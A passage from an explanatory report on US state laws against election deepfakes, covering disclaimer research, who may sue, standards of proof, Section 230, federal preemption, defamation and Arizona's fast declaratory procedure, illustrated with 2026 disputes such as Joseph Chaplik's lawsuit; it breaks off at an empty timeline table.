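A disclaimer may not weaken an ad's argument either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the AI label made no significant difference to that shift, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

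Those messages were written arguments, not fabricated evidence, so the result doesn't transfer directly to deepfakes. An argument can be sound no matter who wrote it, but a confession is worthless as evidence once a viewer knows it is fake. The finding applies better to ads that use a fake scene to illustrate a real policy dispute, such as the video of Kipp at the cash register.

The disclaimer can also hurt the campaign that uses it. In 2024, Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people ads from fictional candidates, some with disclaimers based on Michigan's and Florida's wording. Viewers rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried a disclaimer. In attack ads, the disclaimer hurt the attacker but not the target.

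This penalty could discourage deepfakes, but it also gives campaigns a reason to hide the disclaimer or leave it out, which is a good argument for specifying the disclaimer's size and duration. A campaign that uses AI harmlessly may face the same penalty as one that invents a confession. The penalty was probably larger than it would be for a well-known politician, because participants knew almost nothing about the fictional candidate beyond the ad. It may also have shrunk since 2024 as voters have become used to AI in ads.

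None of these experiments measured votes in a real election. Survey participants also pay more attention than someone half-watching a television ad, and they don't see the ad twenty times, hear the target's reply or receive a copy from a friend with the disclaimer cropped out. Repetition could strengthen a fake, while a quick rebuttal and news coverage could weaken it, so the experiments don't show whether a disclaimer would have more or less effect in a campaign.

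Disclaimers on some ads could also make voters trust the rest more. Someone who gets used to seeing "generated using artificial intelligence" may assume that a video without those words is real. That assumption would often have been wrong in 2026, since most of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project counted carried no disclosure.

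## Who may sue, whom, and for what

A candidate depicted in an election deepfake can sue in some states, but in others she can only file a complaint and wait for an official to act. The statutes follow four models: the depicted candidate may sue, a wider class may sue, anyone whose likeness appears in the deepfake may sue, or only the state may act.

### The four models of enforcement

**In Washington, the candidate whose image or voice someone faked may sue.** Twelve days before the election, Santos (2026) reported in *Republican-backed PAC accused of violating Washington AI ad law* that Democrats wanted a political action committee (PAC) to withdraw a mailer. It showed state senate candidate Michael Shepard burning someone's pants, under a headline about the hole he would burn in voters' pockets. The party can make that demand, but only Shepard could sue under the deepfake statute.

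In Mississippi, the person shown in a fake may seek an injunction, and so may the attorney general, district attorneys, any candidate the fake injures, and any party with a nominee in the election. *AG warns Colom to pull A.I. ads or face injunction* (Arrington, 2026) describes an example from the state's US Senate race. On October 1, the Democrat Scott Colom posted a 19-second AI video of a woman resembling Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith hurrying away from reporters. The chair of the state Republican Party complained to the attorney general, Lynn Fitch, on October 22. The next day, Fitch warned Colom that her office might seek an injunction, and he agreed to delete the video.

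Hyde-Smith did not have to sue, and her party could have gone to court if Fitch had refused to act. The drawback is that Fitch, a Republican, pressed Colom's Democratic campaign to withdraw an ad 11 days before the election, and no judge considered Colom's claim that the ad was parody. Fitch's statement did not address the state's satire exemption.

Minnesota also lets prosecutors and other injured candidates seek an injunction, according to *Synthetic Content, Real Regulations* (McCoy and Ovtchinnikova, 2024). California let any recipient of a deceptive ad sue until a federal court blocked the statute.

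Wiley gives Maryland as its example of a state where only the government can enforce the election deepfake law. The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026) makes it a crime to "create, use, or disseminate a deepfake to produce materially false information" if the other conditions are met.

Even the government has only narrow power to get a fake removed. Maryland's election administrator can seek an injunction against "election misinformation" and "election disinformation", but the statute limits both terms to false information about voting rights, election results, or the time, place or manner of an election. The administrator can therefore act against a fake announcement of the wrong polling date, but not against a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. The candidate's only remedy under the statute is criminal prosecution, if a prosecutor chooses to bring charges.

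**Anyone whose likeness appears may sue.** Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* names Montana and Virginia as states where a person can sue over an AI imitation made without permission. Because such a case depends mainly on consent, a disclaimer may not protect the sponsor. However, some states exempt political campaigns from their likeness laws. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (September 2026) reports a court order that concerned Montana's deepfake statute, not its separate likeness right.

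Arizona's HB 2394 combines this model with a deepfake law. The Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions* lets a candidate "or any citizen of this state" sue over a fake of themselves. A teacher faked in a campaign's attack ad could therefore sue, but she would have to show that the fake was deceptive as well as unauthorized.

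### What a plaintiff must prove and can win

The standard of proof varies with the remedy. A *preponderance of the evidence* means a claim is more likely true than not. *Clear and convincing evidence*, a stricter standard, means the claim is highly probable. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

| Law | Who brings the case | Standard of proof | What a win brings |
|---|---|---|---|
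| Washington | Depicted candidate | Clear and convincing evidence | Injunction, damages |
| Arizona HB 2394 | Depicted candidate or citizen | Clear and convincing evidence for a preliminary ruling, preponderance for a final one | Declaratory relief |
| Arizona SB 1359 | Not stated | Not stated | Daily civil penalty |
| Maryland, for a fake of a candidate | Prosecutor | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Fine, prison or both |

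Under HB 2394, a candidate must prove that someone published the fake to at least one other person without her consent. She must also prove either that the publisher failed to convey that it was fake or disputed, or that the fakery would not be obvious to a reasonable person. Since either is enough, a faint disclaimer on a convincing video might not defeat her suit.

The definition of a digital impersonation is a bigger obstacle. Its creator must have intended people to believe it, and it must not be "commentary, parody, satire, criticism or artistic expression". Almost every attack ad criticizes its target, so a sponsor could argue that the word "criticism" excludes them all. Accepting this argument would let candidates sue over hardly any of the ads they care about, but the statute helps the sponsor because it requires judges to construe it narrowly in favor of open debate.

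Arizona requires the stronger proof at the preliminary stage, even though the judge must normally rule within two working days. The candidate therefore needs her best evidence when she files, such as the original footage or witnesses who were with her when the event supposedly happened.

A candidate who wins in Arizona gets a ruling that the recording is fake, but no injunction or damages. Arizona allows those only for sexual deepfakes of people who are not public figures, and a candidate is almost certainly a public figure. She also cannot recover court costs if nobody contests the case.

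McCoy and Ovtchinnikova explain that in Washington a candidate can seek an injunction and "general or special damages". General damages compensate for harm such as a damaged reputation, while special damages cover specific financial losses. A candidate who loses would struggle to put a dollar value on her defeat, because she would have to show that the ad changed the result, rather than the economy or her own record.

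New York lets a candidate depicted in a deepfake obtain an injunction and recover her legal costs. Recovering costs helps a candidate for town council more than a candidate for governor, who probably already has lawyers. A civil penalty usually goes to the government, so it doesn't help the candidate pay her lawyer.

### Arizona's daily penalty

Arizona's other deepfake law, SB 1359, imposes a civil penalty for each day that a creator distributes a deceptive deepfake without the disclosure. The penalty is $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that. These amounts come from the Arizona Legislature's *16-937. Failure to file; penalties; notice; suspension*, a section on late campaign finance reports.

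A committee that distributes an unlabeled deepfake for the last 30 days of a campaign would owe 15 × $10 + 15 × $25 = $525. If it distributes the deepfake throughout the 90-day window, it would owe 15 × $10 + 75 × $25 = $2,025. The borrowed section counts its days from a missed filing deadline, which a deepfake doesn't have, so these totals assume the count starts when distribution does.

Wilson and Woynerowski, who defend Arizona's approach, call the penalties modest. The full $2,025 in penalties would add less than half of one percent to the cost of an average-priced ad in the Wesleyan Media Project's count.

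Legislators removed stronger remedies from the bill. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1359*, an earlier version let candidates seek an injunction. The Senate removed that provision, and the House replaced criminal penalties with the civil one. The final statute doesn't name an official to enforce it. Under the borrowed section, committees pay the "filing officer", who receives their finance reports. But that section was written for committees that file late, while SB 1359 applies to any person who makes and distributes a deepfake.

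### Whom to sue

The sponsor is usually the best defendant because it chose to run the ad, can stop it and often has to put its name on it. When the fake is part of a paid ad, HB 2394 allows a suit only against whoever "originated, ordered, placed or paid for the advertisement". This includes both the committee that paid for the ad and a media buyer that placed it. A freelance designer who only followed instructions could argue that the client originated the ad.

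In Maryland, the designer is easier to hold liable because creating the deepfake is one of the acts the law forbids. A prosecutor would still have to prove the designer's state of mind.

#### People who share the ad

SB 1359 does not apply to people who only repost a deepfake. HB 2394 is less clear, because it covers publishers, and someone who reposts an unpaid video is arguably publishing it.

Section 230 gives someone who reposts another person's deepfake a strong defense. It forbids courts to treat a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied this protection to a woman who had reposted another person's article. A candidate would have a better case against someone who helped make the video or added a false caption.

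#### Platforms

The same rule protects X or Facebook when a user uploads a deepfake, even if the candidate has told the company that it is fake. The company loses this protection if it helps create the content. Washington's statute similarly makes an online service liable only if the service removes the disclaimer or changes the ad to include synthetic media, according to McCoy and Ovtchinnikova.

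Section 230 may not block claims over the use of a person's likeness, because it does not limit intellectual property law. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception includes state likeness rights. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it does. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, Arizona and Washington, limits the exception to federal intellectual property law.

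A candidate can still ask a platform to remove the video under the platform's own rules. Wiley notes that most social media platforms have disclosure rules for political ads. A court order against the person who posted the video may persuade the platform to act even when the order doesn't bind it.

#### Broadcasters

A candidate usually cannot get a television station to drop an opponent's own ad. The federal Communications Act forbids stations to censor ads by legally qualified candidates and requires commercial stations to give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime. In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the US Supreme Court held that a station is not liable for defamation in a candidate's broadcast because it is not allowed to censor it.

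Stations can refuse ads from super PACs and other outside groups, so a warning letter is more likely to work against those ads. Some deepfake laws still protect the station if it runs them. Washington exempts federally licensed broadcasters. Maryland exempts a station that was paid to run a deepfake only if it made "a good faith effort" to establish that the ad was not deceptive. This gives the station a reason to check the ad before accepting payment.

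#### Anonymous and foreign makers

In most states, a candidate who doesn't know who made a deepfake can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order the platform to hand over account records. Courts often require some evidence for the claim before they identify an anonymous poster, who can contest the request. This process can easily take longer than the time left in the campaign.

Under Arizona's HB 2394, a judge can rule that a video is fake even if the defendant doesn't appear, provided that the candidate swears to her complaint and explains why she could not serve him. The claim normally lapses if she hasn't served anyone within 90 days, but if the ad was posted in October, the election will be over by then. Against an absent defendant, a ruling that the video is fake is more useful than an injunction because the candidate can show it to voters without his cooperation. A maker in another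 country could ignore an injunction if he had no money or business in the United States.

### Ads in races for Congress

The Federal Election Campaign Act, which regulates money in federal campaigns, partly determines whether a state can apply its deepfake law to a congressional race. The act and its rules override state law "with respect to election to Federal office", according to the accompanying regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Effect on State law*.

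The argument against the states starts from the breadth of those words. Federal law already requires campaign ads to identify who paid for them, so a state that requires another disclaimer on the same ad adds to a federal system. In Advisory Opinion 2012-10, the Federal Election Commission concluded that federal law overrode New Hampshire's disclaimer rule for telephone surveys when a federal campaign ran the survey and it mentioned only federal candidates. The opinion did not involve AI and does not bind courts, but New Hampshire's rule resembled a disclosure rule for deepfakes. McCoy and Ovtchinnikova likewise thought it unlikely that Minnesota could apply its ban to ads about federal candidates, even though the ban's text seems to cover them.

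States can reply that the regulation lists what federal law displaces: rules on committee registration, financial disclosure by committees, and limits on contributions and spending. The list does not mention fabricated images. The regulation also lets states prohibit "voting fraud" and "similar offenses". That exception fits a deepfake that announces the wrong election date better than one that invents a confession, because voting fraud concerns how people cast ballots, not how they choose a candidate.

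The states' better argument is that federal law hardly addresses the problem. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) explains that federal candidates and their agents may not fraudulently claim to speak or act for another candidate or party. Some members of the Federal Election Commission doubted that this rule covers a damaging fake when viewers can tell that the depicted candidate didn't make the ad. Public Citizen, which wanted the commission to apply the rule to deepfakes, also acknowledged the rule's "narrow reach".

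In 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule, saying that the existing ban applies to fraud by any technology and that it would consider cases individually. The Institute for Free Speech (2024), which opposed a new rule, had argued that false AI ads were a matter for defamation law and outside the commission's authority. If so, it is harder to claim that Congress meant only the commission to regulate them.

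The question remains unsettled because the rulings against California's and Hawaii's deepfake laws were based on free speech and Section 230. A ban on deceptive content seems somewhat safer than a disclosure rule because it doesn't add another notice to those federal law requires. General laws on defamation or likeness are safer still because they apply to everyone, not just campaigns.

People invoked state laws in federal races in 2026 anyway. Fitch's warning in Mississippi was one example. News From The States reported another in Michigan, where a supporter of Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress, accused a super PAC in a complaint of using AI without the required disclosure. The super PAC, which is registered with the Federal Election Commission, had spent $365,000 on cable ads attacking Brink. Arizona's HB 2394 covers any office filled in a state-run election, including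 seats in Congress.

Officials elsewhere have been more cautious about federal races. Louisiana excluded them from its law, and the chair of California's campaign finance agency has said the agency can't really regulate federal campaigns. Because Colom deleted his video, no judge had to consider whether Mississippi's law applied to a Senate race.

### Defamation as the alternative

A candidate in any state can sue for defamation if someone publishes a false statement of fact that damages her reputation. She doesn't have to show that anyone used AI, and the suit doesn't depend on a pre-election window. The Inquirer (2026) reported that Bob Harvie, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, sued a PAC and a consultant in August over what he said were false claims about his role in an FBI investigation. A deepfake statute would not cover an accusation made only in words.

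The main obstacle is the standard the US Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which requires a public official to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Later decisions extended this standard to candidates and other public figures. When the Wisconsin Senate candidate Eric Hovde sued a PAC and media companies over an attack ad in 2024, Erin Chlopak of the Campaign Legal Center told WPR that suits over false campaign ads are rare because they almost always fail.

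Lawsuits over deepfakes could succeed more often than that record suggests. In an ordinary case, the campaign being sued can say that it relied on a newspaper article or misunderstood a vote. But a campaign that invents a video of its opponent confessing to a bribe knows that she never confessed.

Proving that a campaign knowingly changed a candidate's words may not be enough to show knowing falsehood. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the change must also materially alter the words' meaning. A campaign could therefore defend a fake speech by arguing that it fairly restated the candidate's real position. Walker reported that an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate nominee in Texas, combined real and inaccurate statements by James Talarico. A court hearing such a case would have to separate the distortions from the accurate parts.

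A clear disclaimer also weakens a defamation claim, because viewers who know a scene is invented may not take it as a statement of fact. Defamation law gives nobody a remedy for a fake that flatters a candidate.

Timing is another weakness of defamation suits. Judges rarely order a speaker to stop before a trial has established that the speech is defamatory, so a candidate who sues in October is mostly seeking damages that would come after the election. A deepfake statute that authorizes an injunction gives her a basis to ask for an order before trial, although a judge must still consider the sponsor's right to free speech.

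Candidates can sue for defamation and under a deepfake law in the same case. Joseph Chaplik, who was seeking the Republican nomination for a US House seat in Arizona, sued a PAC on July 9, 12 days before the primary. According to Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC’s attack ads*, he alleged that its ads misstated his voting record and violated the state's laws on AI images. Candidates cannot recover damages under Arizona's deepfake laws, so any money he won would come from the defamation claim.

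## Getting a court order before people vote

A lawsuit usually takes months, but a candidate who finds a deepfake of herself in October has only days. In that time she has to save a copy of the ad, identify its sponsor, decide whether to send a warning, file, notify the other side, persuade a judge and make sure the sponsor obeys. Most deepfake laws that let a candidate sue allow her to seek an injunction, which can stop the ad but is hard to get quickly. Arizona's HB 2394 lets her seek a declaration that the recording is fake. A declaration should come sooner, but it leaves the ad running.

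### Preparing the case

The campaign should save the whole ad before it contacts anyone, because the sponsor can delete a post or replace it with a version that has a disclaimer. A screenshot of a video is poor evidence, since the sponsor can say the disclaimer appeared a few seconds later. The campaign also needs the web address, account name, date, and time.

Public ad libraries can show how widely an ad ran. In Joseph Chaplik's case in Arizona, Google's Ads Transparency Center showed that one attack ad had started running in early June and appeared more than 420,000 times, according to Phoenix New Times.

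The best evidence that a scene is fake is usually the unaltered footage, if any exists, and a sworn statement from the candidate. AI detection software is weaker evidence because it can label real footage fake and fake footage real, and a judge who has to rule within days has little time to learn how a particular program works.

Voters can sometimes identify the sponsor of a paid ad by reading the small print. In September 2026, blue signs reading "Democrats for Biggs" appeared around Phoenix in support of Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. Gomez (2026), in *La letra pequeña detrás de “Demócratas por Biggs”*, traced them to Turning Point PAC - Arizona, a conservative group.

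A candidate who wants a court order before the election can move faster by suing only the people she can already connect to the ad. Each additional defendant has to be notified and may have a lawyer who asks for more time. Chaplik suspected that his opponent, Jay Feely, was involved in the ads against him, but he had no direct evidence. In his complaint, he named the super PAC and its treasurer and said he could add Feely later if he found evidence.

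### Demand letters

Many candidates send a demand letter, often called a cease-and-desist letter, before they sue. It costs little and sometimes works within a day, but it has no legal force of its own, so the recipient can ignore it.

In Wisconsin, Rebecca Cooke's lawyers sent a letter on September 30, 34 days before the election, to Derrick Van Orden, the Republican congressman she was trying to unseat. Raw Story's *MAGA lawmaker gets scathing warning about 'AI slop' ads* (2026) identified the sender as Ben Stafford of Elias Law Group. The letter singled out a video that Van Orden had posted on X in August. Walker reported that an AI-generated Cooke says in the video that she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to every "illegal alien". Van Orden publicly mocked the letter with an AI-generated duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt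 yelling "cease and desist".

Cooke called the videos defamatory and threatened legal action (Epperson, 2026, *Cooke calls Van Orden’s AI deepfake videos defamatory, threatens legal action*). Defamation law may have been a stronger threat than Wisconsin's deepfake law, which carries a penalty of at most $1,000 per violation and may not apply to a congressional race. The videos used her voice as well as her image, and Van Orden could hardly claim he thought she had said those words. He could argue that the video was parody because nobody would believe a candidate had said she was enthusiastic about corruption.

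Cooke's timing was also a weakness, because the letter came at least 30 days after the August post. Judges often treat a long delay as a sign that the harm isn't urgent, so she would have had to explain why she needed an emergency order in October but not in September.

Jessica Bichler had even less legal support for her August letter to state senator Michael Lee, a Republican. North Carolina has no deepfake law, and in *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023) a federal appeals court found that the state's old criminal law against false derogatory reports about candidates was probably unconstitutional. Bichler could still threaten to sue for defamation, but a suit would probably not produce an order before November. Her letter mainly served to put her objection on record and give reporters something to write about.

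A useful letter attaches proof that the scene is fake, cites the statute, identifies the exact posts or broadcasts, and sets a deadline in hours. It also asks the sponsor to keep its records, including messages with the ad's designer. If the sponsor keeps buying airtime after receiving the letter, it will struggle to claim it thought the scene was real. That helps under any law that requires the sponsor to have known the scene was fake, including Arizona's disclosure law, SB 1359.

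A letter also gives the sponsor time to prepare. The candidate's lawyers should therefore draft the lawsuit while they wait for a reply.

### What a judge must find

In federal court, a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction has to meet the four-part test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). She must show that:

- she is likely to win the case;
- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
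- the balance of hardships favors her;
- the order is in the public interest.

Judges apply much the same test to a temporary restraining order. State courts use their own versions, and a deepfake statute can change them.

Irreparable harm is the easiest part for a candidate to prove. Money can't restore votes she lost because of a fake confession, and courts don't rerun elections because an ad was false. Under Arizona's general law on injunctions, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2394*, a judge can grant an injunction if the other side is about to violate the plaintiff's rights in a way that would make the final judgment ineffective. That ground fits a candidate who would otherwise have to wait until March for a judgment against an October ad.

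Proving that she is likely to win is much harder for the candidate. She has to show that the ad probably meets every condition of the statute, including those about what its maker knew or intended, before she can demand the maker's emails. The sponsor will probably also argue that the statute violates the First Amendment. A judge who finds that argument convincing will deny the order even if the video is plainly fake.

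The hardships are similar on both sides, because an order that wrongly stops an ad for the last week of a campaign also causes the sponsor a loss it can't recover. The public has an interest both in honest elections and in hearing political arguments.

In federal court, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the sponsor only if sworn statements show that irreparable harm will occur before the sponsor can respond. The candidate's lawyer must also describe any efforts to notify the sponsor, or explain why the court shouldn't require notice. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, so an order against an ad that appears 12 days before an election could last through election day. The judge can require the candidate to put up money to cover the sponsor's losses if the order turns out to be wrong.

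### Why courts resist stopping political speech

Lawyers call an order that forbids speech in advance a *prior restraint*. Since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court has treated such orders as presumptively unconstitutional. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the Court reversed an order that had stopped a Chicago neighborhood group from handing out leaflets about a real estate broker. The First Amendment protects campaign ads at least as strongly as it protects those leaflets.

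The Supreme Court has been particularly strict about orders issued without hearing the speaker. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), local officials obtained a ten-day order against rallies by a white supremacist party without trying to notify it. The Court held this unconstitutional, even though a judge had reason to fear disorder. A campaign or super PAC with a published address and a lawyer is easy to notify, so a judge will probably insist on hearing from it.

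Gregg Leslie, who directs the First Amendment Clinic at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that an order for a group "to stop speaking during election season" is a powerful remedy. He said judges rarely grant one.

The case for an injunction is stronger against a deepfake than against an ordinary attack ad. The judge only has to decide whether the candidate said the words in the recording, not whether she is soft on crime. Under a disclosure rule, the judge can also choose a milder order that lets the sponsor keep running the ad if it adds the disclaimer. But such an order makes the sponsor say something it doesn't want to say, which raises a separate First Amendment problem.

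An injunction binds the sponsor, its agents, and people who knowingly help it break the order. If the sponsor disobeys, the candidate can ask the judge to hold it in contempt and fine it. The order doesn't bind thousands of strangers who have already copied the video, so it works much better against a television ad than against a clip that has spread online. The sponsor can ask an appeals court to suspend the order immediately, and even a short suspension may last until Election Day.

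### Arizona's two-day declaration

HB 2394 avoids many of these difficulties by giving the candidate a different kind of order. Its sponsor, Republican representative Alexander Kolodin, said he wanted to balance the fight against deepfakes with free speech, according to Axios' *How Arizona is trying to fight election deepfakes* (2024). The Senate passed the bill 29-0 and the House gave it final approval 57-0, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the final bill, *HB 2394*.

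A candidate has two years to sue from when she learns, or should have learned, of the fake. She files in the superior court of the county where she lives.

A candidate can meet part of the law's test by showing that a reasonable person wouldn't find the fakery obvious. Taft's *Emergency Act Signed into Law To Prevent Digital Impersonation*, a law firm's summary, reverses this condition and says the fakery must be obvious. A candidate who relied on that summary could prepare evidence that helps her opponent.

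For a quick ruling, called preliminary declaratory relief, she must also prove one of five things:

- she is a candidate, and the election is within 180 days of her request;
- the fake shows her naked or in a sexual act;
- it shows her committing a crime;
- without the ruling, she can expect significant personal or financial hardship or lost job opportunities;
- without the ruling, her reputation will suffer irreparable harm.

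A candidate in the last months of a campaign meets the first condition automatically. She doesn't have to show irreparable harm, and the statute doesn't require the judge to weigh hardships or the public interest. But she needs clear and convincing evidence of everything she has to prove.

Arizona law requires a ruling within two days after the date the assigned judge receives the complaint and the motion, excluding weekends and court holidays. If the clerk takes a day to assign the case after the candidate's lawyer files, the ruling can come a day later. A lawyer should send the motion with the complaint, mark both as urgent, and call the judge's office to confirm they arrived.

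The candidate must make diligent efforts to serve the defendants and promptly give them actual notice. The publisher has a right to present evidence before the judge rules. If the judge rules against an absent publisher, the order must state when it expires, so the candidate should ask for a date after the election.

The statute forbids a court or jury to consider the findings of a preliminary ruling later, in the same case or any other, so a candidate who wins one can't use it afterward to prove defamation. Either side in a contested case can also demand a jury trial before the court makes the declaration permanent.

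HB 2394 allows injunctions only against sexual fakes of people who aren't public figures, so a candidate will almost never qualify. Even a private citizen must prove that the publisher knew the recording was fake, or failed to correct the problem within 21 days of finding out. A candidate keeps her other legal claims under the law, so she can seek an injunction on another ground, such as defamation, in the same lawsuit.

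Rose Law Group Reporter's *Arizona’s new deepfake law is well-Intentioned, but fatally flawed* (2024) criticized the law because a candidate can't sue a publisher that was paid to run the deepfake. A sponsor could pay for the ad in advance, and the publisher could keep running it even if it knew the ad was fake. This is a correct reading of the text, but allowing suits against publishers wouldn't help a candidate much if she still couldn't get an injunction.

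### Why a declaration may be easier to defend

The sponsor can keep running the ad after losing in court, so a declaration isn't a prior restraint. It also doesn't impose jail time or damages. Kolodin intended the candidate to use the ruling in her own campaign (Fischer, 2024, *Arizona Gov. Hobbs signs law against 'deep fakes'*). This fits the usual First Amendment preference for answering false speech with more speech, and a judge's ruling is a better answer than a candidate's own denial.

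The judge also has a narrow question to decide. Kolodin told the Arizona Daily Star that the law targets impersonation, whether or not the statement is false, and compared a deepfake to signing someone else's name on a loan document. A judge can rule that a candidate never gave a speech without deciding whether she holds the opinions in it. Rodriguez, who spoke for the ACLU, agreed that impersonation was a problem but wanted safeguards and preferred a bill that required intent to defraud or harass.

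Wilson and Woynerowski add that large damage awards can lead people to censor themselves for fear of being sued. Arizona reduces that fear by not letting candidates collect damages. But a volunteer who made a satirical video would still have to hire a lawyer on two days' notice or risk losing by default.

Seeking a declaration also carries a risk for the candidate. If the judge denies her motion because the ad is parody, or because her evidence falls just short of clear and convincing, the sponsor can announce that a court refused to call the video fake, and many voters won't read the judge's reasons. A candidate with weak proof might do better to dispute the video at a press conference than in court.

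No court appears to have ruled on whether HB 2394 is constitutional. Its supporters have good arguments, but a sponsor may not need to make a constitutional argument if a judge reads the law's exclusion of "criticism" broadly.

### Priority in other states

Some other states move candidates' cases ahead of ordinary lawsuits without setting a deadline as short as Arizona's. California's AB 730 gives a candidate's request for an injunction the same priority on the court calendar as certain election cases. New York gives these cases automatic priority and expedited proceedings. It also directs judges to grant preliminary relief if the candidate will more likely than not win and a remedy is still possible before the election. This standard is easier to meet than the federal test because the candidate doesn't have to prove irreparable harm separately.

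A candidate can lose the benefit of priority if the defendant moves the case to another court. A sponsor based in another state can often move it to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake. The state court must then stop work on the case until a federal judge sends it back. A federal judge might not follow Arizona's two-day rule, which the legislature wrote for the superior court. Moving the case is harder if the candidate asks only for a declaration, because the sponsor has to show that the ruling is worth more than $75,000.

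### Joseph Chaplik's lawsuit

Chaplik, a former state representative, sued Conservatives for Effective Government, a super PAC based in Virginia, and its treasurer, Chris Marston, on July 9, 2026. The Republican primary in Arizona's 1st Congressional District was 12 days away. Neither Phoenix New Times nor Leslie could find another case that had cited either of the state's two deepfake statutes.

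The suit concerned two kinds of ads. One was a 19-second video claiming that Chaplik "failed to protect our kids" because he had voted against a 2025 bill on AI-generated child sexual abuse images. He and 17 other members had voted against it at first, but he voted for the corrected version at final passage, which the video didn't mention. He sued over the video for defamation. The deepfake statutes didn't help him because his complaint was about a misleading account of a real vote.

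The other ads were billboards and street signs with an AI-generated image of Chaplik. The image showed him in front of an empty office building, wearing a "Worker Power" T-shirt with a black fist on it, beside the words "Say No! To Job Killer Joe Chaplik". The slogan apparently referred to his opposition to a bill that helped Axon, the maker of Tasers, build a headquarters in Scottsdale. The signs didn't disclose the use of AI. Chaplik claimed they violated both HB 2394 and SB 1359 and falsely presented him as a union sympathizer.

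His claim under SB 1359 looked strong on two points, since the signs were up within 90 days of the primary and carried no disclosure. He still had to show that the super PAC meant to deceive people with a realistic fake. The super PAC could answer that the T-shirt was a visual joke about his record, much as Dan Patrick's campaign said of its Texas football ad. Under HB 2394, it could also argue that the sign was criticism.

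Chaplik asked for damages and a preliminary injunction to stop the ads. The injunction was the most difficult order to get. Leslie said Chaplik would need proof, such as internal emails, that the defendants knew their statements were false, and would need it before the two sides exchanged evidence. He also said candidates often file such suits as part of a campaign, partly to publicize their side of the story. Chaplik's campaign, however, had not publicized this one.

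The court had not held or scheduled a hearing when Phoenix New Times reported on the case on July 15, six days before the primary. A ruling would have been due on Monday, July 13, if Chaplik had filed a motion for preliminary declaratory relief with his complaint and the assigned judge had received both on July 9. The newspaper mentions his request for an injunction but not a motion of this kind. He may not have used the one procedure that guaranteed a quick decision, or the papers may have reached the judge late.

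Chaplik also started late. The video had been running since early June, and in a debate in late June he complained about the signs, calling them "identity theft". If he had filed for a declaration the morning after the debate, he could have had an answer about three weeks before the vote.

He evidently lost the primary, because in August *Abortion splits Shah, Feely in Arizona's top swing seat* (Sajjadi, 2026) described the general election as a contest between Feely and Shah. Feely had President Trump's endorsement, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the signs. No ruling in the lawsuit had come to light by early December.

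### What other candidates obtained

Another dispute that could have tested HB 2394 arose in the East Valley, the suburbs east of Phoenix. In early September, two Turning Point activists posted an AI-generated image of someone closely resembling Lorena Austin, a Democratic state representative from Mesa, posing with the Spanish version of the "Democrats for Biggs" signs. Swarner (2026) pointed out in *There's a problem with these 'Democrats for Biggs' signs* that Austin had never posed for the photo, and Rummel and Barchenger (2026) reported in *Arizona Democratic lawmaker* Austin's statement that the images were fake. Austin threatened to sue Turning Point PAC for misusing the lawmaker's identity, and by September 18 the images were gone.

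This would have been a better test of HB 2394 than Chaplik's case. The image made a Democrat appear to endorse a Republican, with no criticism of anyone and no obvious joke. Austin would still have had to choose the right defendant, because the activists posted the image, and the group that paid for the signs may not have paid for the posts.

The table lists the first formal step in six disputes from 2026. The day counts run to the primary in Chaplik's case and to November 3 in the others.

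| Person depicted | State | First step | Days before the election | What happened to the deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Chaplik | Arizona | Lawsuit | 12 | No removal reported |
| Jessica Bichler | North Carolina | Demand letter | More than 60 | No removal reported |
| Lorena Austin | Arizona | Threat to sue | About 55 | Activists deleted it |
| Vikki Goodwin | Texas | Criminal complaint | 45 | Gone the next day |
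| Rebecca Cooke | Wisconsin | Demand letter | 34 | Opponent posted another AI video |
| Cindy Hyde-Smith | Mississippi | Party chair's complaint to the attorney general | 12 | Opponent agreed to delete it the next day |

Of the six, only Chaplik's is known to have led to a lawsuit by a candidate under a deepfake law. No court is known to have issued an order in such a suit before voting ended. Other suits may have gone unnoticed, because lawsuits in county courts often get no press coverage.

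In three of the six disputes, the deepfake came down without a court order. These are too few cases to show which approach works best, and a sponsor may delete an ad for its own reasons. But Mississippi's example suggests that a threat is more effective when it comes from an official who can go to court right away.

### An ad released 12 days before the election

Suppose a super PAC releases a deepfake of an Arizona candidate on Thursday, October 22, 2026, 12 days before the election. The candidate immediately sends a demand letter, and she has a lawsuit ready to file by Friday afternoon.

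The last two columns of the table show the estimated share of all ballots already cast at the start of each day. One is for a state where half of voters vote early, and the other for a state where four in five do, which is closer to Arizona. Both assume that early voting opens 27 days before the election and that the number of ballots cast each day rises steadily, though actual returns would be less regular. If *E* is the share who vote early and *d* is the number of days left, the share already cast is *E* × ((27 − *d*) / 27)².

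| Days left | Date | What happens | Cast, if half vote early | Cast, if four in five do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
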